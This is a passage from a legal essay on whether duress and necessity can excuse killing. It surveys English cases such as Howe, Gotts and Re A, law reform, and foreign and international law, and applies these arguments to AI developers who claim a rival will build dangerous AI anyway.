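Stephen had offered the best argument on the other side a century before. He wrote that criminal law is itself a system of threats, and that it would be strange to withdraw the threat of punishment as soon as a criminal makes a threat of his own. In his view, the law should forbid crime most clearly when the temptation is strongest. This isn't convincing as an account of deterrence, because someone who expects to be shot within the minute has little reason to worry about prison. The Law Commission doubted that such a person would know about the rule or obey it. Stephen's argument works better when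 the threat leaves some time to think, but a person with that time can often go to the police, and the defence fails if they could have done so. Howe and Bannister were with Murray again the night after the first killing, so they might well have lost on that ground even without a general bar.

### Gangs, mercy and Parliament

Griffiths was worried about who would use the defence. Stephen had feared that criminals could give their agents immunity by threatening them, and *Lynch* shows how that might work, since a paramilitary group that needs a driver can force someone to drive by threatening him. The Law Commission answered that members of criminal and terrorist groups cannot use the defence. Innocent people whom terrorists coerce can use it, and the Commission saw no reason to deny it to them because others might lie. It is still hard to disprove a threat made in private, but prosecutors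 face the same difficulty with every crime for which courts allow duress, including some very violent ones.

Lord Jauncey took the worry further in *Gotts*. He observed that the old writers had in mind offences with one or two victims, at a time when criminals could not easily obtain the means to injure many people. He suggested that Parliament consider withdrawing the defence of duress for all very serious crimes. The legal scholar Glanville Williams made a narrower proposal about treason, for which courts have sometimes allowed the defence. He would have refused it where the treason endangers hundreds or thousands of lives, because fear for oneself cannot justify that. Neither suggestion is law, but Williams's is unusually close to the AI developer's case because it applies to people who endanger thousands of lives, even if nobody dies.

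The argument that officials can show mercy has a practical weakness. Because the life sentence for murder is mandatory, a coerced killer depends on a prosecutor's decision before trial, or a minister's or the Parole Board's decision after conviction. Hailsham thought the loss of a clear right to a defence "not an excessive price to pay" for emphasising the sanctity of life. The Law Commission reasonably thought a claim of duress should be assessed at trial, where witnesses give evidence and lawyers can question them. Dudley and Stephens did receive mercy, but only after the public had taken up their case.

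Some of the judges in *Howe* probably decided the case as they did out of deference to Parliament. Lord Brandon thought it illogical, and could not think it just, that duress should be a complete defence to every lesser crime (leaving treason aside) but not even a partial defence to murder. Lord Bridge would have preferred Stephen's view that duress should only reduce the punishment. The courts might then have gone on to let it reduce murder to manslaughter, as provocation did, but he thought it was too late for judges to do so. Critics still object to the contrast with provocation. Arenson (2014), in *The Paradox of Disallowing Duress as a Defence to Murder*, contrasts the bar, which made murderers of people who killed to stay alive, with the law's long-standing concession that people who killed in a temper when their victims provoked them could be guilty only of manslaughter.

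Hailsham answered the objection that the Lords were changing the law themselves by overruling *Lynch*. He said they were restoring it to what almost everyone had taken it to be before 1975. He also noted that Parliament had "conspicuously, and perhaps deliberately" declined to act, though the Law Commission later said that Parliament had never had the chance to consider both sides. Deference to Parliament is a reason for judges to leave the bar alone, but not a reason to think it right. Brandon voted for the bar in *Howe* even though he thought it unjust, which is relevant to anyone who cites the case as moral guidance.

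### If the victim lives

The law after *Howe* is strangest when the defendant means to injure but not to kill. Suppose a gang forces a man to stab someone. If the victim survives, the charge is wounding with intent to do grievous bodily harm, and duress is a full defence, but if the victim dies of the same wound a few weeks later, the charge is murder and duress is no defence.

The judges in *Howe* knew this. Lord Mackay gave the example of a person who receives a very short sentence for a minor part in a wounding, but who could face life imprisonment on the same facts if the victim died. Lord Hailsham blamed the definition of murder, which includes killers who intended only serious injury. Lord Griffiths said the result "may not be logical but it is real", because it comes from the law's special regard for human life. But Hale's maxim hardly fits a defendant who intended only serious injury,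 because he never decided that an innocent person should die.

Attempted murder is the reverse case, since the defendant must have intended to kill but nobody has died. Griffiths had said in *Howe* that the bar should cover it, though he did not have to decide the point. The question came before the Lords in *Gotts*. Benjamin Gotts was seventeen when he stood trial for trying to kill his mother. He said that his father had threatened to shoot him unless he killed her. When the trial judge ruled that duress was no defence, Gotts pleaded guilty. The judge put him on probation for three years, which the law would not have allowed if his mother had died and he had been convicted of murder.

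Lord Jauncey, who gave the main speech for the majority, found that the old books did not settle whether duress was a defence to attempted murder. Attempted murder had been a minor offence until 1861, so Hale and Blackstone had little reason to mention it. He decided the question on policy grounds, saying that only chance separates an attempted murderer from a murderer, and relied largely on two pairs of examples. In the first pair, a man stabs someone meaning to kill, but surgeons save the victim. Another man inflicts almost the same wound meaning only to injure, and his victim dies because nobody finds him in time. Jauncey thought it indefensible to give the first man a defence and refuse it to the second. In the other pair, a bomber tries to destroy an airliner in flight, but the bomb goes off on the ground and injures about 200 people. A second bomber means only to disable the pilot of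 a light aircraft before take-off, but accidentally kills him in the air. If duress were a defence to attempted murder, the first bomber could go free, while the second would be sentenced to life imprisonment.

Lord Keith, dissenting, doubted that a person under duress has a truly evil intent. He imagined terrorists forcing a man to drive explosives into a checkpoint by threatening his wife and children. If the bomb killed no one, Keith thought, the driver would probably be as relieved as everyone else. Lord Lowry, who also dissented, thought that the older law had never graded crimes by wickedness and that only "the stark fact of death" could make sense of its anomalies. He added that extending the bar would not deter anyone, since a person who sets out to kill already has no defence if the attempt succeeds. He also disliked changing the law at the expense of a defendant who might have had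 a defence when he acted. Lord Templeman agreed with Keith that Parliament ought to settle the question, but in the meantime voted with Jauncey.

Jauncey was right about luck, but his argument would also deny duress to a man who stabs to injure and whose victim happens to live. That man too differs from a murderer only by luck, yet he keeps the defence. Prosecutors had charged Gotts with wounding with intent as well as attempted murder. If they had gone ahead with the wounding charge alone, he could have pleaded duress before a jury on the basis of the same threats and perhaps been acquitted. Keith called that unsatisfactory. The law has become no more consistent since then. The Law Commission notes that duress is available to people accused of conspiring to murder.

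The judges in *Gotts* disagreed about the purpose of the bar. Lowry tied it to causing a death, even unintentionally, while Jauncey also tied it to intending to kill, even if nobody died. Someone who knowingly takes a small risk of killing people, and happens to kill nobody, has neither caused a death nor tried to cause one.

### Attempts at reform

The Law Commission has changed its mind several times about whether duress should be a defence to murder. In 1977 it recommended allowing the defence, and trusted juries to assess it. In 1989, after *Howe*, its draft criminal code kept the bar for both murder and attempted murder. By 1993 it wanted to allow the defence again. In 2005 it proposed that duress should only reduce the most serious kind of murder to a lesser one, but asked whether juveniles, who are less able to withstand threats, should have a complete defence. Its final report in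 2006 recommended a full defence to murder and attempted murder for everyone.

The 2006 conditions were strict. They would have required a threat of death or life-threatening harm, although a threat of serious injury is enough for duress in other cases. The usual conditions about escape, fault and ordinary courage would also have applied. Most controversially, the defendant would have had to prove the defence on the balance of probabilities, whereas in other cases the prosecution must disprove duress beyond reasonable doubt.

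The report gave the example of a taxi driver, much like Lynch, whom a gunman forces to drive to a place where the gunman says he may shoot someone. If he does, both men face a murder conviction and a mandatory life sentence. The Commission thought it wrong to stigmatise someone, even with a manslaughter conviction, for acting as a person of ordinary courage might have done. It also considered duress a stronger excuse than provocation or diminished responsibility (a mental condition that partly excuses a killing), because people who plead those defences have not killed to save an innocent life.

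According to the Law Commission, duress divided the people it consulted more than any other part of the 2006 review, although they generally agreed that it should be some sort of defence to murder. The legal academic Rogers opposed a full defence. He argued that people who intend death decide that one innocent person's life is worth more than another's, and that this decision "is not theirs to make". Mackay said something close to this in *Howe*. The argument applies best to someone who intends the death, and less well to the taxi driver, who may be hoping throughout that the gunman will change his mind. Rogers preferred a conviction for second-degree murder, which would leave the judge free to choose the sentence, and he considered a full acquittal politically unthinkable.

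Professor Wilson also favoured a partial defence, but he wanted the offence to have a separate name. The coerced killer would avoid the mandatory sentence and the label of murderer, but the conviction would still record responsibility for an innocent person's death. This seems the best of the compromises. It meets Brandon's complaint that duress was not even a partial defence, and it preserves the most valuable part of the bar, the public acknowledgement that the victim had a right not to be killed.

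Professor Ashworth objected to making defendants prove duress. The Commission had argued that duress is unusually hard for prosecutors to disprove, but where it is one person's word against another's, an innocent defendant will find it just as hard to prove. Ashworth concluded that nobody should risk conviction for failing to prove their innocence. The objection is strong, especially when a defendant who fails to prove duress faces a life sentence.

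The government carried out most of the Commission's proposals on provocation and diminished responsibility in 2009 but rejected the rest, including those on duress, saying that the time was not right for such a large reform. In December 2024 the Ministry of Justice asked the Commission to review the law of homicide again. In August 2025 the Commission published a call for evidence on many questions, including whether duress should apply to homicide, on which it had not yet formed a provisional view. It also asked which other full defences it should review, and these could include necessity.

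The Law Commission has since split its review, and consulted on the offences first, from 17 June to 30 September 2026 (*Law of homicide*, 2026). It proposed dividing murder into two degrees, with a mandatory life sentence only for people who intended to kill. Someone who killed but meant only to cause serious injury could receive a shorter sentence, so judges could take duress into account in those cases even if the bar stayed. The Commission also suggested changes to manslaughter that would affect people who kill by taking risks, and a verdict of "murder with a partial defence", which could suit duress if the Commission returns to its 2005 compromise. It expects to publish its proposals on defences and on sentencing for murder in the summer of 2027, and its final report in 2028. *Howe* and *Gotts* remain the law until Parliament acts on the proposals.

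## Which legal systems do allow the defences for killing?

The criminal codes of many countries allow courts to excuse a killing under duress, although the majority of the Privy Council in *Abbott* found it incredible that any civilised society could do so, whatever threats the defendant had faced. In 1997, two judges at the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the wars in the former Yugoslavia, surveyed the world's laws and found that common-law systems, apart from a few American states, refused the defence of duress to people who had killed the innocent. Civil-law systems, which rest on comprehensive codes more than on earlier judgments, generally had no such exclusion, although several required the harm done to be proportionate to the harm threatened.

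### The American rule and the Model Penal Code

Most American courts follow Blackstone, and the California Supreme Court's *People v. Anderson* (2002) is a leading modern example. People at a camp near Eureka suspected Margaret Armstrong of molesting two girls. They beat her, tied her naked to a bush and left her there. When she got free, Robert Anderson and Ron Kiern, the father of one of the girls, caught her and put her in the boot of Kiern's car. Anderson admitted handing Kiern the rock that Kiern then hit her with, but said Kiern had threatened to beat him up if he refused. Kiern testified that Anderson had said Armstrong had to die. The jury convicted Anderson of first-degree murder, and he appealed because the trial judge had not let the jury consider duress as a defence to that charge.

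Six of the seven judges held that duress is no defence to any murder in California. Like Hailsham, they thought the death of an innocent person was at least as great a harm as the death of the person under threat. They also feared that a gang could protect its killers by creating an "internal reign of terror". Their most distinctive argument was that a person can always choose to resist, and that refusing to kill will rarely, if ever, lead inevitably to death. Even if it is true, this is a poor reason for a general bar, because the defence's ordinary conditions already exclude defendants who could have resisted or escaped, and the argument does not apply to those who could not.

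The judges also had to interpret a Californian statute that, since 1850, had allowed duress as a defence to any crime except one "punishable with death". All murder carried the death penalty in 1850, but only first-degree murder with special circumstances does now, so Anderson argued that duress was a defence to all other murders. The majority replied that the law of duress should not change whenever the law of capital punishment does. On Anderson's reading, a coerced killer might be guilty of a capital crime or of no crime at all, depending on whether he had murdered someone before. Justice Kennard accepted Anderson's reading but agreed that he had produced no substantial evidence of duress.

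Anderson argued that duress should at least reduce murder to manslaughter. The majority admitted that there were policy arguments for this but left them to the legislature. They also saw a technical problem. Duress is a defence to manslaughter, so a defendant might use it once to reduce the charge and again to win an acquittal.

Kennard's dissent raised the harder case of an innocent driver who kills someone when fleeing robbers force him at gunpoint to drive recklessly. The charge could be implied-malice murder, California's counterpart of extreme-indifference murder, which requires a conscious disregard for life but no intention to kill. The majority answered that the driver could not plead duress, but that the threat would be highly relevant to whether he had shown that disregard. An AI developer facing such a charge could make the same argument about competition, though a jury would probably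 find it less persuasive than an argument based on a threat at gunpoint.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for state legislatures to adopt or adapt, does not exclude murder from its duress defence. Section 2.09, as set out in vLex's *Model Penal Code*, requires that someone used or threatened unlawful force against the defendant or another person, and that a person of reasonable firmness in the same situation would have been unable to resist. Defendants lose the defence if they recklessly put themselves in a situation where duress was probable. The official commentary calls the law "hypocritical" if it sets a standard that judges are not prepared to say they could meet themselves. Coleridge had said almost the opposite, that judges must often set standards they cannot reach.

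Section 2.09 is also broader than the common law because the threat need not be deadly or imminent, according to vLex. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Duress*, requires a threat of imminent force but, like Section 2.09, contains no exception for murder. Neither text requires a jury to weigh one harm against another. The seriousness of the crime still matters, since a person of reasonable firmness who would break a window to avoid a beating would not kill to avoid one.

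The Code's duress section covers only unlawful force from other people. Nobody had threatened Dudley, so he would have had to rely on the Code's separate choice-of-evils section. A developer whose only argument is that rivals are moving fast would have to rely on it too.

### Canada and other heirs of English law

Section 17 of Canada's Criminal Code excuses people who commit crimes under threats of immediate death or bodily harm, but excludes murder and many other offences, including robbery and arson. Tanha explains in *The Availability of the Common Law Defence of Duress to Principals* that Canadian judges have narrowed this exclusion. In *Paquette* (1977), a man drove two others to a robbery after one of them pointed a gun at him, and they shot a bystander. The Supreme Court of Canada held that section 17 applies only to the person who commits the offence, so an accomplice to murder can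 still use the common-law defence. Canada has kept the distinction between killers and accomplices that the House of Lords abandoned in *Howe*.

Two appeal courts have since disagreed about whether killers can use the defence. In *R v Aravena* (2015), the Ontario court confirmed that accomplices can use it and suggested, without having to decide, that killers probably should be able to as well. It relied on a constitutional principle called moral involuntariness, which forbids the state to punish someone who had no realistic choice. The judges gave the example of a woman who must choose between the life of an innocent stranger and that of her own child (quoted in Canadian Lawyer, 2015). Because both are innocent, killing the stranger is not necessarily the greater evil.

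The Manitoba court refused to follow *Aravena* in *R v Willis* (2016) and upheld the exclusion for killers. It added that Willis would have failed anyway, because a reasonable person would have gone to the police. The Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear appeals in *Aravena* in 2016 and in *Willis* in 2017, so the law remains unsettled. Tanha prefers *Aravena*, partly because the Manitoba judges assumed that a person told to kill or die always has a lawful alternative. The California judges made much the same assumption, and Tanha is right that it is sometimes false.

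A developer would face a different obstacle in Canada, where the Supreme Court held in *R v Ryan* (2013) that duress requires a threat made to compel the offence. A rival who builds a dangerous system may put everyone's life at risk, but does not demand that anyone else build one.

Other countries whose law comes wholly or partly from England are also divided:

| Legal system | Is duress a defence to murder? | Main conditions or exclusions |
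|---|---|---|
| Ireland | No | Judges stated the exception in 1934 |
| India | No | The code also excludes capital offences against the state |
| New South Wales | No | The common-law bar applies |
| Queensland and Tasmania | No | Their codes also exclude crimes of serious injury |
| Canada | For accomplices; unsettled for killers | The harm done must not exceed the harm threatened |
| Victoria | Yes | The threat must be of death or really serious injury |
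| Western Australia | Yes | The response must be reasonable |
| Australian federal law | Yes | The response must be reasonable |
| South Africa | Yes | A reasonable person might have done the same |

The Irish rule rests on *Attorney General v Whelan*, a case about receiving stolen money, so the judges did not need to say anything about murder to decide it. Ireland's Law Reform Commission reopened the question in its 2006 consultation paper. India's exclusion of murder has a firmer basis, because it has been in the Penal Code since 1860, and Parliament kept it when it replaced that code in 2023.

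The committee that drafted Australia's model code found no principled reason to exclude murder, according to a guide from the Attorney-General's Department. It relied on the requirement that the defendant's response be reasonable, so people must sometimes suffer the threatened harm rather than obey. The federal code addresses the worry about gangs with a separate rule, which the University of Nottingham's *Duress* reproduces. A defendant cannot rely on threats from people with whom he was voluntarily associating to carry out that kind of conduct. This would deny the defence to a willing gang member but not to Lynch, if the IRA really did force him to drive.

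South Africa's highest court went furthest, in *S v Goliath* (1972). In a passage that two of the Lords in *Lynch* quoted with approval, it reasoned that ordinary people value their own lives above other people's, and that only heroes deliberately give up their lives for others. The law never demands more than is reasonable from people accused of other crimes, and the court saw no justification for making murder an exception.

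### Unlawful but excused in Germany

German law distinguishes between whether an act was lawful and whether the person deserves blame for it. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, an act that averts an imminent danger is lawful only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. Killing an innocent person to save oneself fails that test, since one life does not outweigh another. The state also cannot kill innocent people just because doing so would save more lives, as the Constitutional Court confirmed in 2006 when it struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners.

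Section 35 then excuses people who break the law to avert a present danger to life, limb or liberty, if there is no other way to avert it and the danger threatens them, a relative or someone close to them. They lose the excuse if they could fairly be expected to bear the danger, for example because they caused it or have a special legal duty to face it. The excuse applies whether the danger comes from a person or from nature, as *Duress by threats in German law* explains, although scholars still dispute how to classify threats.

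In the *Mignonette* case, this approach would have made the killing unlawful without necessarily convicting both Dudley and Stephens. Parker could lawfully have fought back, and Brooks could have defended him, because the attack was unlawful. Stephens would have had a reasonable claim to be excused. Dudley's claim would have been weaker, since he was the captain and may have helped to cause the danger.

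Separating whether a killing was wrong from whether to excuse the killer removes much of the reason for an absolute bar. Hailsham and Mackay worried that an acquittal would allow one person to decide that another innocent person should die, but a German court can call the killing wrong and still excuse the killer. An English jury can only find a defendant guilty or not guilty, and an acquittal is easy to mistake for approval. Under article 18 in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code of 21 December 1937* (1937), Swiss courts also reduce the penalty for people who could reasonably have been expected to accept the loss, and impose no punishment on people who could not have been expected to accept it.

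False claims of duress remain a problem under the German approach. Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, collected many post-war cases in which German courts acquitted people who had taken part in Nazi killings. In 1954 a Dortmund court tried nineteen members of a police company that had shot 110 Jews from the Warsaw ghetto, and excused all but one on the ground of duress. Cassese relied on such cases as evidence of the law but seriously doubted whether the courts had got the facts right. At one British trial of Germans who had killed escaped airmen, defence lawyers could not give one example of anyone who had died for refusing such an order. The German acquittals are probably the best evidence for Griffiths's fear about relaxing the law, though better fact-finding might have prevented them.

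### The soldier at Branjevo farm

The Yugoslavia tribunal had to choose between these traditions in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. On 16 July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, his unit helped shoot about 1,200 unarmed Muslim men and boys at Branjevo farm. Erdemović killed about 70 of them. By his account in *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997), he refused at first, and his comrades told him that if he felt sorry for the victims he could line up with them and die too. He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and the trial judges sentenced him to ten years.

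On appeal, Judges McDonald, Vohrah and Li held that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, while Judges Cassese and Stephen dissented. The ICTY's *Erdemovic case* (1997) summarises their opinions. McDonald and Vohrah found no settled international rule, so they chose one partly for policy reasons. They argued that international law must protect the vulnerable in wartime, when commanders often threaten soldiers who hesitate to commit atrocities. They reasoned that if national courts refuse the defence for killing one person, an international court could hardly allow it for a massacre. They also expected more courage from soldiers, who know their work may kill them.

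The two judges denied that their rule demanded heroism. Unlike an English court sentencing a murderer, the tribunal could reduce a coerced soldier's sentence by any amount, and in a suitable case impose no punishment. This discretion removes one of the main objections to *Howe*, though the soldier would still be convicted of a war crime.

Cassese thought conviction mattered. He would have allowed duress as a defence to any crime if the defendant met the usual conditions about the threat, escape and fault, and the crime was not disproportionate to the threatened harm.

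Cassese accepted that a killer would usually fail the test of proportion, and perhaps always would if he saved his own life by taking the victim's. But a member of a firing squad may be unable to save anybody. If he refuses, the others shoot the prisoners and then shoot him. Cassese gave the example of a van driver who unknowingly takes prisoners to their execution. The killers then order him to shoot one of the prisoners, to ensure his silence. Cassese did not think society could reasonably expect the driver to die without saving anyone, or call him a criminal if he obeyed. Stephen agreed, adding that the old English writers had objected to choosing one life over another and had never considered a case where the victims would die whatever the defendant did.

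An Italian court had acquitted a man called Masetti on this ground after he organised the execution of two partisans. In their opinion for the ICTY, McDonald and Vohrah rejected the exception as a compromise that would excuse a soldier whose victims were doomed but convict a parent who shot innocent people to save a child, although nobody could reasonably expect either of them to refuse. That is a good argument against making this the only exception, but it does not show that there should be none. Cassese also objected to the majority's reliance on policy, because he thought that judges who make criminal law this way risk punishing people under rules that did not exist when they acted.

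Even Cassese wanted a trial, rather than an immediate acquittal, to establish whether the threat was real, whether the victims would have died anyway, and whether Erdemović had joined his unit knowing that it meant to commit such crimes. Instead Erdemović pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and in 1998 the tribunal sentenced him to five years.

Payam Akhavan, who had helped to prosecute the case, later questioned the policy argument by asking why civil-law countries show no sign of the social evils that English judges predicted (quoted in *No Excuse*, 2014). McDonald and Vohrah had already answered that threats are far more common in war than in peacetime. This supports a special rule for soldiers, but it does little to defend the English bar, which applies to everybody.

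### The Rome Statute

Unlike the tribunal's rule, Article 31(1)(d) of the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court allows duress as a defence to every crime the court can try, including murder as a war crime. The article, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, requires a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the defendant or someone else. The defendant must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he is trying to avoid.

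The threat may come from other people or from circumstances beyond the defendant's control, so Ambos, in *Other Grounds for Excluding Criminal Responsibility*, calls the article a mixture of duress and necessity. On its wording, the defence might succeed for a person who kills one innocent person to save another, because the harm caused is no greater than the harm avoided. It would fail for a soldier who shoots seventy people to save himself, unless the judges accepted Cassese's point that the victims would have died anyway. Because the wording refers to the harm a person intends, someone who means to save lives but knowingly takes a small risk of killing many more could also meet the condition on harm, though the act would still have to be reasonable.

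In practice, the article has not made acquittal easy. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda abducted Dominic Ongwen as a child, and he rose to become one of its commanders. He pleaded duress, but the court rejected the plea, convicted him of 61 crimes and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

### Proportion without a bar

The bar is therefore one of several considered approaches, and a country without it can still convict most people who kill under pressure. Norway's code does not exclude murder from the defence, but it requires the danger to be especially significant compared with the harm done. During the last months of the Second World War, three Norwegian policemen took part in executing a compatriot whom a Nazi court had condemned to death. A Norwegian court later accepted that they would probably have been shot for refusing, but still did not treat their act as lawful. McDonald and Vohrah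 read this as a finding that the harm was out of proportion to the threat. Masetti's judges had acquitted him on rather similar facts, so the outcome of a proportionality test can depend a good deal on the court applying it.

Some codes also take account of how likely the harm is. Under section 34 of the German code, judges must weigh the degree of danger to each interest as well as the interests themselves. Section 81 of India's old Penal Code gave the example of a steamship captain who, through no fault of his own, is about to run down a boat with twenty or thirty passengers. He can avoid it only by turning, at the risk of hitting another boat with two people aboard. If he turns in good faith and hits the second boat, he commits no offence, provided the danger he meant to avoid was great enough to excuse the risk. Indian law does not allow duress as a defence to murder, but it clears this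 captain, who does not intend to hit the second boat and may miss it.

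## May someone be killed to save more people, or because they would die anyway?

In September 2000 the English Court of Appeal allowed doctors to perform an operation that was certain to kill an innocent child. The case, *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001), usually called *Re A*, is the nearest that English law has come to accepting necessity as a defence to murder. The judges relied partly on the fact that the child would soon have died anyway. Some people say that, in a sense, everyone whom AI might kill would also die anyway.

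### Jodie and Mary

The twins, whom the court called Jodie and Mary, were born in Manchester that August, joined at the pelvis. Each had her own brain, heart and lungs, but Mary's lungs did not work, her heart pumped very little and her brain was severely underdeveloped. She lived only because Jodie's heart pumped blood to her through a shared artery. The hospital expected the strain to make Jodie's heart fail within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer, which would kill both girls. Specialists from Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, thought the twins might live for many months or even a few years, but not long term.

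Surgeons could separate Jodie and Mary. They put Jodie's risk of dying at about 6% in a planned operation and 60% in an emergency one, and expected her to lead a fairly normal life afterwards. Mary would die within minutes after they cut the artery. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, could not agree to kill one daughter to save the other. The hospital asked for a declaration that the operation would be lawful, a judge granted it, and three appeal judges upheld his decision.

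The surgeons knew that Mary would die, so the judges had to explain why the operation would not be murder, and they gave three different explanations. Lord Justice Ward thought the doctors owed conflicting duties to the two girls and could choose the lesser evil. He also compared the operation to defending Jodie from an attacker, since Mary, though blameless, was draining her lifeblood. Lord Justice Robert Walker held that separation was in both girls' interests and that its purpose was not to kill Mary. Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity, which he said requires three things:

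- The act is needed to avoid inevitable and irreparable evil.
- The person does no more than is reasonably necessary for that purpose.
- The evil inflicted is not disproportionate to the evil avoided.

Brooke took these conditions from Sir James Fitzjames Stephen, who had added that they did not cover shipwrecked sailors who kill a boy to eat him. But Brooke did not think Coleridge's objections in *Dudley and Stephens* settled the twins' case. Nobody had to choose a victim, because Mary could not live long whatever the surgeons did, and in nearly every such case doctors would have time to go to court first.

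Ward did not want the decision read widely, so he confined it to cases that meet three conditions. It must be impossible to save one person without causing another's death. The second person's continued existence must inevitably kill the first within a short time. The first must be able to live independently, while the second never could, even with treatment. Ward also denied that a doctor may kill a patient merely because the patient cannot survive.

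Even within those limits, the decision may not be a very reliable precedent. In *Separating conjoined twins*, a note on clinical law for a British hospital, Wheeler (2019) doubted that surgeons could still rely on it, and thought they might have to persuade a jury either that they had not committed murder or that they had a defence. The judges' disagreement adds to the doubt because it left later courts without a single principle to follow.

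### The hijacked airliner

Brooke thought his reasoning would also cover an aircraft that is out of control, running out of fuel and heading for a crowded town. The people inside are "destined to die", so bringing it down on waste ground would only hasten their deaths while saving many others. The German law on shooting down hijacked airliners, which the Constitutional Court struck down in 2006, depended on much the same idea.

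The Federal Constitutional Court's *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006) explains that if the state killed passengers to save others, it would treat the passengers as mere objects and deny them the value that every human being has for his or her own sake. The court held that this was true even if they might die anyway, because the constitution protects human life and dignity however long a person has left. It also rejected the suggestion that people who board an aircraft consent to its being shot down, calling this an "unrealistic fiction".

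The judges had no such objection to shooting down a pilotless aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers, who are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up their plan. But the law was void even for those cases because the federal government had no power to use military weapons in this kind of emergency. The court was deciding what a statute may authorise in advance, and did not decide whether to punish a pilot who fires without authority.

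This decision is hard to reconcile with *Re A*. Mary was no more responsible for the danger than an airline passenger is, and Ward's comparison with self-defence is close to an argument that the German judges condemned, that the passengers have become part of the weapon. A defender of *Re A* could reply that the surgeons did not use Mary, since they would have been glad if she had survived. But a fighter pilot would be equally glad if the passengers survived, so the reply probably works as well for the pilot as it does for the surgeons.

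The better distinction is how certain the facts are. Doctors had examined Mary for weeks, and a second hospital had checked their conclusions. A minister deciding whether to shoot down an airliner may have only minutes, and the German judges pointed out that he will not always have complete or correct information. The hijackers might be bluffing, or the passengers might overpower them.

### Do the numbers decide?

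The American drafters of the Model Penal Code were much more willing to allow killing one person to save several. The Code's choice-of-evils section, 3.02, justifies an act that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one the law against the act is meant to prevent. The section has no exception for murder. *Slaughter of the Innocents* (Lyons, 2013) quotes the official commentary, which calls it "ethically preferable to take one innocent life than to have many lives lost". The drafters reasoned that the law of homicide exists to protect life, and that a killing which saves more lives than it takes may serve that purpose.

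On this view the victim need not be doomed. Dudley and Stephens would have had a serious defence, because three men lived and one boy died. Someone who kills one person to save only himself would not, because one life does not outweigh another. Lyons himself prefers the principle of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause a death that he foresees but does not intend, but never one that he intends. The drafters said that this principle would allow many of the killings they had in mind.

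Other lawyers have been wary of deciding such cases by counting lives. In a Canadian case of 1984, which Brooke discussed in *Re A*, Justice Bertha Wilson said that a court judging necessity must consider the rights at stake and cannot simply count the lives saved and lost. Brooke also quoted Andrew Ashworth, who saw a strong social interest in saving the larger number but criticised the Code for not requiring an imminent threat. Ashworth feared that without this limit, people would try to justify all kinds of conduct by its good overall effects.

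An AI developer who claims that building a dangerous system will save lives in the long run is a good example of what worried him. Under one safeguard in the Code, people who recklessly or negligently brought about the situation, or misjudged the need to act, cannot use section 3.02 against a charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough, such as manslaughter. A developer who helped to start the race could therefore lose the defence to such a charge.

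### The argument from doom

Brooke and the German parliament both relied on a version of what one might call the argument from doom:

1. The victim will die soon, whatever anyone does.
2. Killing the victim now therefore takes little from them.
3. The killing will save people who would otherwise die.
4. So the killing is justified.

The argument is most persuasive in a case from the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. An army corporal told the inquest that dozens of people were in the water at the foot of a rope ladder, in danger of drowning, and that a young man, frozen by cold or fear, had blocked the ladder for at least ten minutes. The corporal finally told others to push him off. Nobody saw the young man again, but many people climbed to safety. According to *Necessity and Murder* (Tamblyn, 2015), nobody was prosecuted.

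The second premise is the weakest. English law does not treat killing a dying person as a lesser crime, and Ward took care not to change that. Losing an hour of life is a smaller loss than losing forty years, but it does not follow that other people may kill someone who has only an hour left.

Tamblyn's version does not need this premise. He would make it lawful to kill one particular person in a group if everyone in the group is virtually certain to die imminently and together from the same cause, and killing that person is the only way to save any of the others. His reason is that it is better to save some life than none. He thinks duress can still be no defence to murder, because a person who kills under threat passes his own death on to someone else, whereas the victim in Tamblyn's cases was already facing the same death as the rest.

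Richard Parker's case fails this test, because the jury found only that he was likely, not certain, to die before the others. Tamblyn mainly objects that killing any of the four would have fed the rest, so Parker was not the only possible victim, and that the law should not protect whoever is "strongest or sneakiest".

Mary fits much better, because separation could save Jodie and nothing could save Mary. Tamblyn dislikes Brooke's description of Mary as "self-designated" for an early death, which sounds like consent. He argues that both girls were dying because they were joined, so it is irrelevant that Mary would have died at once if born alone. He is right about the phrase, but the weakness of Mary's organs matters because it meant only Jodie could be saved. Mary fits the imminence requirement rather loosely, since she had months to live and possibly longer.

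Tamblyn would allow the state to shoot down the airliner, because everyone on board and in the target building would otherwise die in the same crash. The German judges would answer that the passengers have the same rights however little time they have left. One can accept Tamblyn's principle and still oppose the law, because officials acting on a forecast made in minutes would sometimes kill passengers who would have survived.

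### A rival will build it anyway

AI developers use the argument from doom when they say that a rival will create the danger whatever they do. On this argument, a company that builds the technology makes no one worse off, because everyone would face the risk anyway. In the closest legal precedent, Judge Cassese thought a coerced soldier in a firing squad might be excused for shooting a prisoner because the others would have shot the prisoner anyway.

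But people who face a 10% risk from a rival's system will probably survive it, so a developer who kills them takes nearly all the life they could expect. A second dangerous AI system can also increase the risk to them, whereas another soldier's shot makes no difference to a prisoner whom the other soldiers will kill anyway. If the rival goes ahead regardless, people must survive both systems.

The argument's third premise also fails unless the developer makes people safer. A company whose system is as dangerous as its rival's saves nobody by building it first. Cassese's soldier saves nobody but himself, which is why he has an excuse and not a justification, but he would die if he refused, whereas a company that withdraws from the race loses money and influence.

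### Bostrom's risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many people to the dangers of advanced AI, argues differently, starting from the fact that everyone now alive will die. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for a global ban on advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette and compares building such AI to risky heart surgery on a patient who would otherwise die.

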